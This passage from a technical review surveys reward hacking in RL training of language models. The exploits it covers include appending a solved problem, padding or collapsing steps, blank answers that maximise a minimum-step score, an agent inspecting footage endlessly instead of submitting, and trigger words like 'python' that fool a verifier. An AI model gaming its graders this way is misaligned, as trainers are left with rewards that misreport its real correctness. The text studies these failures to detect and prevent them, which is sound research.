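where λ is the weight of the process reward. Suppose a rollout reaches a wrong answer and has an outcome advantage of −0.58, but one of its steps has a process advantage of 1.73. With λ = 0.5, that step's total is −0.58 + 0.87 = 0.29, so training makes the step more likely even though the answer was wrong.

The rule for combining step scores matters as much as the scores themselves, because a policy can exploit a bad rule even when the judge scores every step correctly.

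### Three exploits in ScalePRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found three exploits while training a 7-billion-parameter maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO. Their judges were 14-billion-parameter models that check a solution step by step and then mark the whole solution correct or incorrect. To train the judges, they had a 32-billion-parameter model verify each solution 16 times and used the majority verdict on each step, so they needed no human labels or answer keys.

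**Appending a solved problem.** The simplest reward was y alone. The policy learned to make its attempt and then add a different problem that it could solve. On a question about how many minutes a walk takes, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and then did the same multiplication again. The judge gave this response 1.0. With both kinds of step-checking judge, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME problems fell to nearly zero. Training with a judge that gave only an overall verdict also failed, but not until about update 400.

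Rahman and colleagues fixed this by setting the reward to zero unless the response had exactly one answer block, one boxed final expression and nothing after the answer.

**Inflating the number of steps.** They also tried adding the share of steps that the judge marked correct:

r = 0.4 × (k/n) + 0.6 × y

Here n is the number of steps and k is the number marked correct. A 4-step solution with one wrong step earns 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.90 if the judge still passes it overall. If the policy spreads the same work over 20 steps, one of them wrong, it earns 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 = 0.98. If the judge fails the solution, the two rewards are 0.30 and 0.38. In both cases, padding adds 0.08 to the reward without improving the mathematics.

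That is small compared with the 0.6 for a correct verdict. But when all the rollouts for a problem get the same verdict, the step term alone determines the advantage, and GRPO magnifies the small difference. One padded rollout among four then gets the same advantage as a single correct rollout among four would.

Rahman and colleagues show a problem about number bases on which the policy reached the correct answer in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270. The longer solution includes steps about needing to understand the notation, and a mistake in listing divisors that is later corrected. With one wrong step in each solution, going from 19 steps to 39 would raise the reward by only 0.011. The training reward rose steadily during this run, but the formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four they compared.

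A second formula, Selective Advantage, led to inflation for a different reason. It keeps the rollout's ordinary advantage on correct steps when that advantage is positive and on incorrect steps when it is negative. All other steps get zero. As solutions grew longer, the judge struggled to evaluate them and marked few steps wrong, so nearly every step in an accepted solution kept its positive advantage. The formula also penalizes long failed solutions only lightly. If the judge flags one step in a failed 40-step solution, training discourages that step, and the other 39 get zero advantage.

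The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a process reward for matching human-written critiques. When the reward measured recall (the share of the human points that the model covered), the model produced far too many critiques. Also penalising irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, and responses became extremely long. The paper fixed this by having the grader check for repeated arguments first.

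A policy trained with Global Step-Reward, a formula from earlier work, learned to put its entire solution into one step. The formula gives each step +1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it is not, where K is the number of steps in the solution. It then normalises these rewards across all steps of all rollouts for the problem, and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step to the end.

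Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1/1 = 1, whereas a longer solution has its reward divided among its steps. Ten correct steps at 0.1 each also add up to 1, so the division alone would not matter. The problem comes from subtracting a common average from every step. If one rollout has a single correct step and another has ten, the 11 step rewards average 0.18 and have a standard deviation of 0.26. The single step gets (1 − 0.18)/0.26 ≈ 3.16, and each of the ten gets −0.32, which adds up to −3.16 at the start of the longer solution. Training therefore encourages the shorter solution and discourages the longer one, even though both are entirely correct. The step term has a weight of only 0.2 in the full formula, but it is the only term that differs when the verdicts are equal.

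In both of these formulas, the policy controls the denominator. It chooses n and it chooses K.

### Scorers that accept an empty answer

Using the lowest step score as the reward for a response removes the incentive to pad, since extra steps cannot raise the minimum. But they can lower it, so the safest response is a very short one that contains nothing to mark wrong.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw this happen within 100 updates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with only a process reward model for feedback. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores a response by its lowest-scoring step, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and received a reward of 1.0 with 0% accuracy.

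They also tried a scorer from another developer, Skywork, that estimates the chance of success, and used its score for the last step as the reward. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, they had another model reword the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. Similar rewording had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions in an earlier test of a larger Skywork model, which suggests that training can expose weaknesses that a fixed test set misses. However, such a small policy could solve hardly any AIME problems to begin with, so the experiment shows reward rising without real improvement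 but is weak evidence of how a capable model would decline.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained two scorers on the same solutions from the same starting model. One learned from human step labels, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities a language model assigned to each step being correct. When picking the best of eight solutions, the two had nearly identical average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

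Both scorers' rewards were computed with a formula that approximates the minimum step score. With the scorer trained on human labels, training collapsed in under 50 updates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The policies ended up producing blank or nearly blank responses, which that scorer rated at about 0.65. With the unsupervised scorer, both models completed all 532 updates with no sign of reward hacking.

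The unsupervised scorer could also be hacked. Gadetsky and colleagues used it to train the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and at around update 100 the model began writing one correct opening step, such as naming the two points it would substitute into an equation, and then stopping. The scorer gave these fragments scores of 0.94 to 0.99.

To find the cause of this difference, they trained a third scorer with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels produced by the unsupervised one. With this scorer, the policy wrote complete solutions as one long step instead of giving blank responses. The type of exploit therefore seems to come mainly from the labels rather than the training method. Checking the final answer on 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent hacking, and in one run hacking started earlier with the check than without it.

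### Where step checking helped

With the format rule in place, Rahman and colleagues trained a policy on the verdicts of their best judge, which writes a short rationale before marking each step. The policy averaged 47.4% over six maths benchmarks, against 43.9% when trained on whether its final answer matched the true one. Some of the benchmarks are tiny, and the lead on each of the two AIME sets was one problem out of 30. But the lead also held on all six benchmarks when the researchers averaged over 16 attempts per problem. A control run with random rewards did not improve.

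The judge checked steps, but the winning reward was its overall verdict, applied equally to every token, so in GRPO it worked like an outcome reward. A similar judge that marked steps without writing rationales reached 44.1%, about level with the answer key, even though it was better at locating errors on a standard test (67.5 against 65.7). Together with the two equally accurate scorers of Gadetsky and colleagues, this result is good evidence that tests on fixed solutions do not show how well a scorer will work in training.

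Rewards for individual steps have also outperformed answer checking. On a smaller set of three benchmarks, Selective Advantage reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the overall verdict and 38% for answer checking. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised scorer, used alone, beat answer checking by about four points on the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and by just under two on the 7-billion-parameter one.

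Some intermediate steps have a right answer that software can check. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, trained models to answer questions about charts. Before answering, the model must name the chart type and reconstruct the data table behind the chart. It earns reward for each correct column heading and cell, and for reasoning that resembles a reference explanation. Sinha and colleagues report higher accuracy than other models of similar size on six benchmarks, with the largest margins on chart types that were not in the training data.

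Two details of their design avoid problems described above. The reward divides by the number of columns and rows in the true table, which the policy cannot change. They also divide advantages by the group's standard deviation only when it exceeds 1, so tiny differences in reward are not magnified. The heading score still measures recall, so the policy may still gain some reward by listing extra headings.

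### Process rewards that helped early and hurt later

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026) provides the clearest case of a process reward that is useful for part of a run. It reports training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers. The agent works in a sandbox with a shell and tools for viewing frames and analysing sound, and has at most 100 turns. The four kinds of task are selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them (Rough Cut), and adding sound and transitions (Fine Cut). Training ran for 50 updates on 716 tasks. The 81 validation tasks came from six films not used in training.

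The outcome reward comes from comparing the finished work with the real trailer, from a language model's judgment, or from both, depending on the task. For the process reward, the software averages three scores of +1, 0 or −1 that a different language model gives each turn. It then compares that average with those for the same-numbered turn in the task's other rollouts, and adds the result to the outcome advantage with λ = 0.5.

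Outcome scores on the validation tasks, averaged over four attempts, were as follows:

| Reward | Selecting | Ordering | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Turns | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + process, fixed λ | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
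| Outcome + process, λ reduced to 0 | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

The last column is the share of rollouts that ran out of turns or another budget. The 0.46 is calculated from the other averages in its row.

With a fixed λ, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30, even though the outcome reward was part of the training objective. The agent had learned to keep gathering evidence. It made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 when trained on the outcome reward alone, and often submitted nothing, which scores zero. On the ordering tasks, the trained agent used 85 turns, while the untrained model finished in about 15.

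The judge's instructions may explain this. A turn earns +1 if it brings in new and relevant information or makes an edit that advances the task, and routine file operations earn 0. A turn gets −1 for repetition only when the same command gives the same output three times in a row, so an agent that looks at a different frame each time avoids the penalty. Suppose that at turn 30 seven of eight rollouts inspect something new and earn +1, while the eighth saves its finished answer and earns 0. The eighth rollout's process advantage for that turn is −2.47, which λ halves to −1.24. Training will then make saving the answer at that point less likely unless the rollout's outcome advantage is above 1.24.

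Early in training this pressure probably helps, because the untrained model looks at too little of the footage. Later the agent already looks at plenty, and looking at more uses up turns it needs to finish. In terms of the covariance rule, high process reward on a turn was correlated with better results at first and worse results later.

Zhao and colleagues therefore kept λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30:

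λ = 0.5 × (1 − (update − 20)/10)³

Because of the cube, most of the reduction happens early, with λ at 0.36 by update 21 and 0.06 by update 25. The resulting model kept most of the extra inspection, viewing 130 images per task compared with 84 under the outcome reward alone, and it usually finished. Its overall score of 0.447 was the highest of any method tested.

Fine Cut accounts for 0.030 of its 0.034 lead over outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Fine Cut rollouts mix good and bad turns more than the others do. In the untrained model's attempts, the judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns positive and 36% negative, whereas on the other tasks it rated at least 43% positive and at most 12% negative. A single score for the whole rollout is least informative when the turns vary that much. On the three shorter tasks, rewarding only the outcome did about as well.

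The evidence for this particular schedule is weaker than the evidence against a fixed weight. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and started the new run from its checkpoint at update 20. Each method had one training run, so the four validation attempts do not measure how much results would vary between training runs. Someone training on a new task would have to track the outcome score during the run to find out when to start reducing λ.

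Zhao and colleagues also tried finer feedback, but it did not help. They trained the model to match, at each token, a copy of itself that was given extra information. The model scored 0.277, slightly below the untrained model, when the copy was given reference answers, and only 0.044 when the copy was given suggestions for the next action.

Results elsewhere are just as divided. Zhao and colleagues cite several visual and computer-interface agents that improved with turn-level rewards, but also other work arguing that outcome rewards are enough if the agent explores widely. Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO already contains an implicit process reward, which is one reason to doubt that an explicit one adds much.

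### Which signals exposed each exploit

The training reward looked good in every one of these runs. Other measurements gave the exploits away:

| Exploit | Training reward | Revealing signal |
|---|---|---|
| Appending a solved problem | 1.0 within 50–100 updates | Test accuracy near zero; a second problem after the answer |
| Inflating steps | Steady rise | Step count climbs |
| Collapsing to one step | Stays high | Step count falls to 1 |
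| Blank responses | Sudden jump | Response length drops sharply and KL divergence jumps |
| Endless inspection | Process reward keeps rising | Turns nearly double; 44% of rollouts never finish |

Step count is easy to record and revealed two of the exploits, but it rose in one and fell in the other, so an alarm triggered only by growing responses would miss a collapse. Step count would also have missed appending, which was obvious to anyone who read a few responses.

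For the video agent, the completion rate was more informative than the number of turns. The best model used 57 turns, compared with 45 for the model trained on outcomes alone, and scored higher. On Fine Cut, however, outcome-only training reduced the average from 87 turns to 65 and also improved the score. Extra turns can mean better work or wasted effort, but a rollout that stops without submitting anything has failed.

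Trainers can also mistake response length for the cause of a collapse when it is a symptom. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for behaviour that looked busy, well grounded and well formatted. Its training score was about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The collapse recurred even with the maximum response length doubled, and the paper attributes it to the structure of the reward.

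## What a flat training reward can and cannot show

A verifier's reward cannot exceed 1, so any training curve that rises must eventually level off. The flat stretch looks like a natural place to stop the run and keep the last checkpoint. But it means only that the average score per batch has stopped changing, which can happen for at least five reasons:

| Cause | Level of the line | True quality |
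|---|---|---|
| The policy has learned the task | Near the top | High |
| It has memorised the training prompts | Near the top | Lower on new prompts |
| It triggers an error in the grader every time | Near the top | Anywhere from good to zero |
| It cannot solve the remaining prompts | Any | Steady |
| All rollouts in each group score alike | Any | Steady, unless something besides the reward is moving the weights |

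The equal scores in the last row usually result from one of the other causes. Once a policy always solves, memorises or games a prompt, all its rollouts for that prompt score alike and GRPO gives them zero advantage. If the verifier accepts each rollout with probability p, then n rollouts all get the same verdict with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

With pass/fail rewards, a group of rollouts gives no signal when all of them get the same reward. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of this for eight rollouts is 0.8% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. The signal therefore shrinks as a policy approaches a perfect score. There is also no signal from prompts the policy never solves. A policy that always solves 70% of its prompts and never solves the rest has a flat reward of 0.70 and gets no signal from any group.

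Progress slows well before the learning signal vanishes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a perfect verifier and finds that the probability w of a wrong answer falls at a rate proportional to (w(1 − w))^1.5. At w = 0.01 that is about 127 times slower than at w = 0.5, so a reward curve that looks flat at 0.99 may still be rising.

Some training methods change what the reward curve shows. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a GRPO variant called DAPO that discards groups whose rollouts all score the same. If the plot averages only the remaining groups, it can never exceed 0.875 with eight rollouts per group, because every remaining group contains at least one failure. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 removes nine-tenths of the errors but moves this average only from 0.82 to 0.87. *Save Your Saturated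 Data* (2026) does the opposite, keeping only maths problems that the starting model solved eight times out of eight. It restores a signal by making two of the eight rollouts in each group wrong, which gives the six correct ones an advantage of 0.58 each instead of zero.

### Acceptance and correctness

Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, then

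correctness = p × (1 − q)

Suppose p stays at 0.9 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Correctness falls from 0.81 to 0.45, but the training reward stays flat at 0.9 because it equals p.

When both quantities change, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

Correct responses increase as the acceptance rate p rises and decrease as the hacked share q rises. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training that follows the exact gradient of the verifier's reward. They prove that some later policy in a run earns more reward but gives fewer correct answers than an earlier one if and only if, at some moment, the rise in q removes correct responses faster than the rise in p adds them. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this happens when q rises faster than p. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it happens even if q rises only 0.56 times as fast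 as p.

However, exact gradient ascent could not produce the example with p fixed at 0.9. Under exact gradient ascent, p rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so if p is perfectly flat, the gradient is zero and the weights do not move. Real training uses small batches, finite steps and often a KL penalty, all of which can move the weights while the reward stays level. A reward curve that looks flat can also be rising too slowly to notice.

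Moya and colleagues give a simple case with one prompt and three responses: one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. Starting from probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their equations give approximately this path:

| Time | Accepted (p) | Correct | Hacked share (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.856 | 0.281 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.945 | 0.258 | 0.73 |
| 52 | 0.987 | 0.185 | 0.81 |
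| 289 | 0.998 | 0.097 | 0.90 |

Between time 15 and time 289, acceptance rises by 0.053 and correctness falls by 0.161. On a noisy plot, that stretch would look flat.

### Why the hacked share grows

In this example, the verifier gives both the correct response and the wrong one a reward of 1, yet the wrong one comes to dominate. The replicator equation would keep their ratio constant, but ordinary gradient ascent favors the more common response, which at the start was the wrong one.

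For policies in general, Moya and colleagues split the growth of the hacked share into two forces. Let c, h and n be the average directions in weight space that make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. Then log(q/(1 − q)), which rises and falls with q, changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(h − c)·(c − n) + q × |h − c|²]

The paper calls the first term in the brackets "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. For example, when a policy learns to present its answers in the required format, this may favour hacks over correct responses if the hacks consist of little besides good formatting. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it restrains hacking.

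The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the gradient favours hacking more strongly as that share grows. In the three-response example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it starts above one half.

That threshold is different when responses share features. Moya and colleagues trained small policies with many responses of each kind, all starting with an acceptance rate of two-thirds. When the initial hacked share was 0.5, correctness fell throughout training. At 0.3, it rose and then fell. At 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose for as long as training ran, so a few accepted errors at the start do not necessarily make correctness fall.

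### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect a growing hacked share if it uses only the training record, which includes the responses, gradients, probabilities and verdicts.

The proof compares two hypothetical training runs with the same verifier, starting weights and random choices. In one, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted responses are wrong. The first batch contains the same responses and gets the same rewards in both runs, so the first update is identical. Each update depends on the verifier's rewards and not on whether the responses are actually correct, so every later update is identical too, and the two training records match exactly. Any alarm based on these records that goes off in the run with errors also goes off in the run without them, and more training data from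 the same verifier cannot help distinguish the two.

Even when some accepted responses are known to be wrong, the reward does not identify which ones. The same responses could be accepted in two scenarios, with the correct and wrong ones swapped between them. Because the reward is identical in both, it cannot show whether a guess about a particular response is right, or whether an adjustment to training removes hacks or correct responses. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it contains no information about which accepted responses are correct.

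The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of correct and wrong labels. Monitoring can still help, because anyone who knows something about the task can exclude many of those assignments. A person who reads a blank response to a maths problem knows that it is wrong, whatever score the grader gives it. That judgment is extra information, even though the response was already in the record. A language model's judgments about transcripts are extra information too. In the runs with step rewards, a sudden drop in response length was a useful sign because people already knew that a near-empty solution could not be right.

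### Audits

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which check whether an accepted response is correct. They use the results to estimate the direction in weight space that makes hacks more likely, and subtract a multiple of it from each update. A refined version first removes the part of that direction that would change the probability of acceptance. If that probability stays the same, making hacks less likely must make correct responses more likely by the same amount.

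They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers. Each run then lasted 20 rounds and sampled 320 responses in total. These are the averages on test prompts over five runs:

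| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, refined correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, refined correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO, plain correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO, plain correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

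All the trained models ended with nearly the same acceptance, but their correctness ranged from 2.2% to 98.4%. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The refinement sped up learning but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, the refined version reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts by round 5, compared with 65.6% for the plain version.

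Audits are also useful without the correction, for estimating q. If a trainer checks 50 randomly chosen accepted responses and finds that half are wrong, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a hacked share of 50% from 10%, but not from 45%.

The experiment shows how far acceptance and correctness can diverge in a real language model, but not how often they do in ordinary training, because the researchers planted the hint and taught the model to copy it beforehand. The audits were also always right, which is easy to arrange for digit replacement and much harder for medical advice.

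The theory assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, but a team may add tests during a run. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If it sometimes does, total correctness is p(1 − q) plus the share of responses that are correct but rejected, and this total can fall because the policy stops producing those responses. Auditing only accepted responses would miss that loss.

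### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

How far a flat reward can mislead depends heavily on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted different faults in an otherwise perfect verifier for decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. No problem appeared twice, so the policy could not have memorised the answers. This is how often the models got fresh problems right in one try:

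| Verifier fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, 50% of the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers at random, 50% of the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
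| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning, although in one case OLMo finished well below the score it reached with an error-free verifier. False rejections tied to a format also delayed learning rather than preventing it, because the policy could learn to avoid the format. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

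False acceptances did more damage when the policy could trigger them. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting nearly 100% of wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. The training reward was flat because the policy had fully exploited the verifier, yet Qwen still got 31% of its sums wrong and OLMo 46%.

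The word "Certainly" led to a plateau and "python" to a collapse because the two words came with different habits. A policy that opened with "Certainly!" went on to do the sum, usually correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage under the true verifier of responses that contain the trigger. They tested three-word triggers, training a new model for each of 51 phrases, and these four show the pattern:

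| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy repeated its instructions over and over. The rarer "let me verify" did no harm, because the policy learned to solve the problems without it. A trigger does harm only if it is common enough at the start for training to reinforce it before the policy learns to solve the problems.

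The initial error rate therefore predicts the final result poorly. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true answer. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the one-sided reward pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. True reward can also decline after a plateau. With one GRPO variant, it stayed level under the near-miss verifier until around step 200, then began to fall slightly.

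Using the true verifier in place of the faulty one once every 10 steps largely rescued the runs that had plateaued, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Errors that only slow learning

Rad and colleagues analyse verifiers whose mistakes are random and reach a much more reassuring conclusion. Their key quantity is

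J = (share of correct responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted)

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores correctness has J = 0. In their model, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero when J is positive, stays constant when J is zero, and rises when J is negative. Training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier but reaches the same final accuracy. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, validation accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted.

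Even harmless random errors by the verifier make the height of a reward plateau hard to interpret. If the verifier randomly rejected a fifth of correct answers, a perfect policy's reward would level off at 0.8. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, Qwen reached a final accuracy of 82.2% when trained with a verifier that accepted half of wrong answers, which corresponds to a reward of 0.822 + 0.178 × 0.5 = 0.91. Training with a perfect verifier produced a better policy, but its reward would be only 0.86.

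The two papers agree that learning plateaus when J falls to zero, which happens if the verifier accepts every correct answer and the policy learns to get every wrong answer accepted too. Rad and colleagues allow for J changing during a run, but J cannot explain the collapse. The verifier with the "python" fault still accepted every correct answer, so J was never negative. Their model fails here because it gives every wrong response the same chance of acceptance. At the start of that run, a response containing "python" earned the reward every time, while an ordinary attempt was right about one time in five.

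Rad and colleagues' conclusion, "rate, not fate", also assumes that training continues long enough. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, accuracy with J = 0.3 ended at 14.6% when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0% when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards. They also cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4.

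Some verifier errors are systematic but beyond the policy's control. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete test suites for programming problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The training reward was too high throughout but did not hide a decline. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce its errors.

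### Improvement behind a flat line

A model can also improve while its training reward stays flat. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one maths problem each. Training on one of these problems raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy as training on 1,209 problems.

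Training accuracy on that problem levelled off before step 100, but average accuracy on six benchmarks rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. With a different training problem, about wind pressure on a sail, average benchmark accuracy rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Wang and colleagues call this "post-saturation generalization". Late in training, the policy's responses to the training problem turned into unreadable multilingual text with the correct calculation mixed in, but its responses to test problems remained normal.

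Part of the reason may be that an accuracy near 100% still leaves some training signal. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight rollouts per copy. If 99% of rollouts are correct, about 10 of the 128 copies will have at least one wrong rollout. When one rollout out of eight is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, so training pushes strongly against the few remaining mistakes. The training loss also included a small bonus for varied output. Training on only that bonus, with no reward for correctness, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 points.

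Much of the gain probably came from skills the model already had. Wang and colleagues found that learning the expected answer format accounted for a large part of the improvement for some training problems. The model could hardly have learned much mathematics from the sail problem, since it could already do most of the steps before training and the answer key gave 12.8 where a more precise answer is 12.7. The benchmark may also have been in the model's earlier training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reproduce the rest for more than half of them. Random rewards raised that model's score by 21.4 points.

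The pattern was reversed with the set of 1,209 problems. Training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy did not improve significantly after step 1,000 and had started to fall. So neither a rising nor a flat training reward reliably shows whether a policy is still getting better at new problems.

Other evidence suggests that large gains after saturation are unusual. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, define saturation as the first update at which the training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. When they trained models on eight maths problems, the results on MATH-500 were:

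| Model | Update at saturation | Gain before saturation | Best further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | None |

The further gains are measured at the best later checkpoint, so they look larger than they would at a checkpoint chosen in advance. A few runs improved more. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on eight graph puzzles, had gained 10.1 points on one type of puzzle when it saturated after 29 updates, and its best later checkpoint added another 7.1. Wang and colleagues chose problems starting from a ranking by how much training accuracy on each had varied, whereas Rahman, Shen and colleagues drew theirs at random within each difficulty level. This may explain some of the difference in results.

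Rahman, Shen and colleagues argue that how a run reaches its reward plateau is more informative than the plateau itself. Models whose reward rose slowly tended to improve on new problems, while those whose reward saturated quickly tended to memorise. The fast learners often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. Yet the fast-learning Llama models produced more diverse responses than the Qwen models throughout training.

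Tests with wrong answers show how little the training reward can reveal about memorisation. These tests corrupted the answers to up to 90% of the training problems. The Llama model's reward curves looked much the same at every level of corruption, but its accuracy on new maths problems got worse once half or more of the answers were wrong. The model had apparently learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

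A slow climb in reward is still only a rough sign of real learning. Trainers can calculate the saturation point only after the run, because it depends on the highest reward reached. The main comparison is also between model families that differ in many ways, so an experiment on a single base model gives stronger evidence. Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained a Llama model on worked solutions with explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning. It then took longer to saturate and did better on new problems. Training on the same prompts with only the final solutions did not have this effect.

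A policy can do well on tests while its training reward stays low. Every 10 steps, Ye and colleagues replaced the accumulated change in each weight matrix with its single strongest component, scaled up to the size of the original change. The training reward was much lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on the test puzzles was only slightly lower, so the extra reward from ordinary training barely carried over to new problems. However, keeping only the strongest component of the weight changes in a finished model usually hurt its performance on other tasks. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on a safety benchmark fell from 77.4 to 73.2.

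### When the policy grades itself

A flat reward is hardest to interpret when it comes from the policy's own answers. Majority-answer training does not need an answer key. It samples several answers to a question from the policy, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every response that matches it. *ScalePRM* also used majority verdicts, but they came from a separate, fixed model.

Suppose five of eight responses to a question give 12 and three give the correct answer, 15. A majority-vote reward averages 0.625. Each wrong response gets an advantage of 0.77 and each correct one gets −1.29, so training makes the correct answer less likely. Once all eight responses give 12, the reward is 1.0, correctness is zero and the advantages vanish. The reward would also have reached 1.0 if 15 had been the majority answer, so a flat reward at 1.0 shows only that the responses agree with each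 other.

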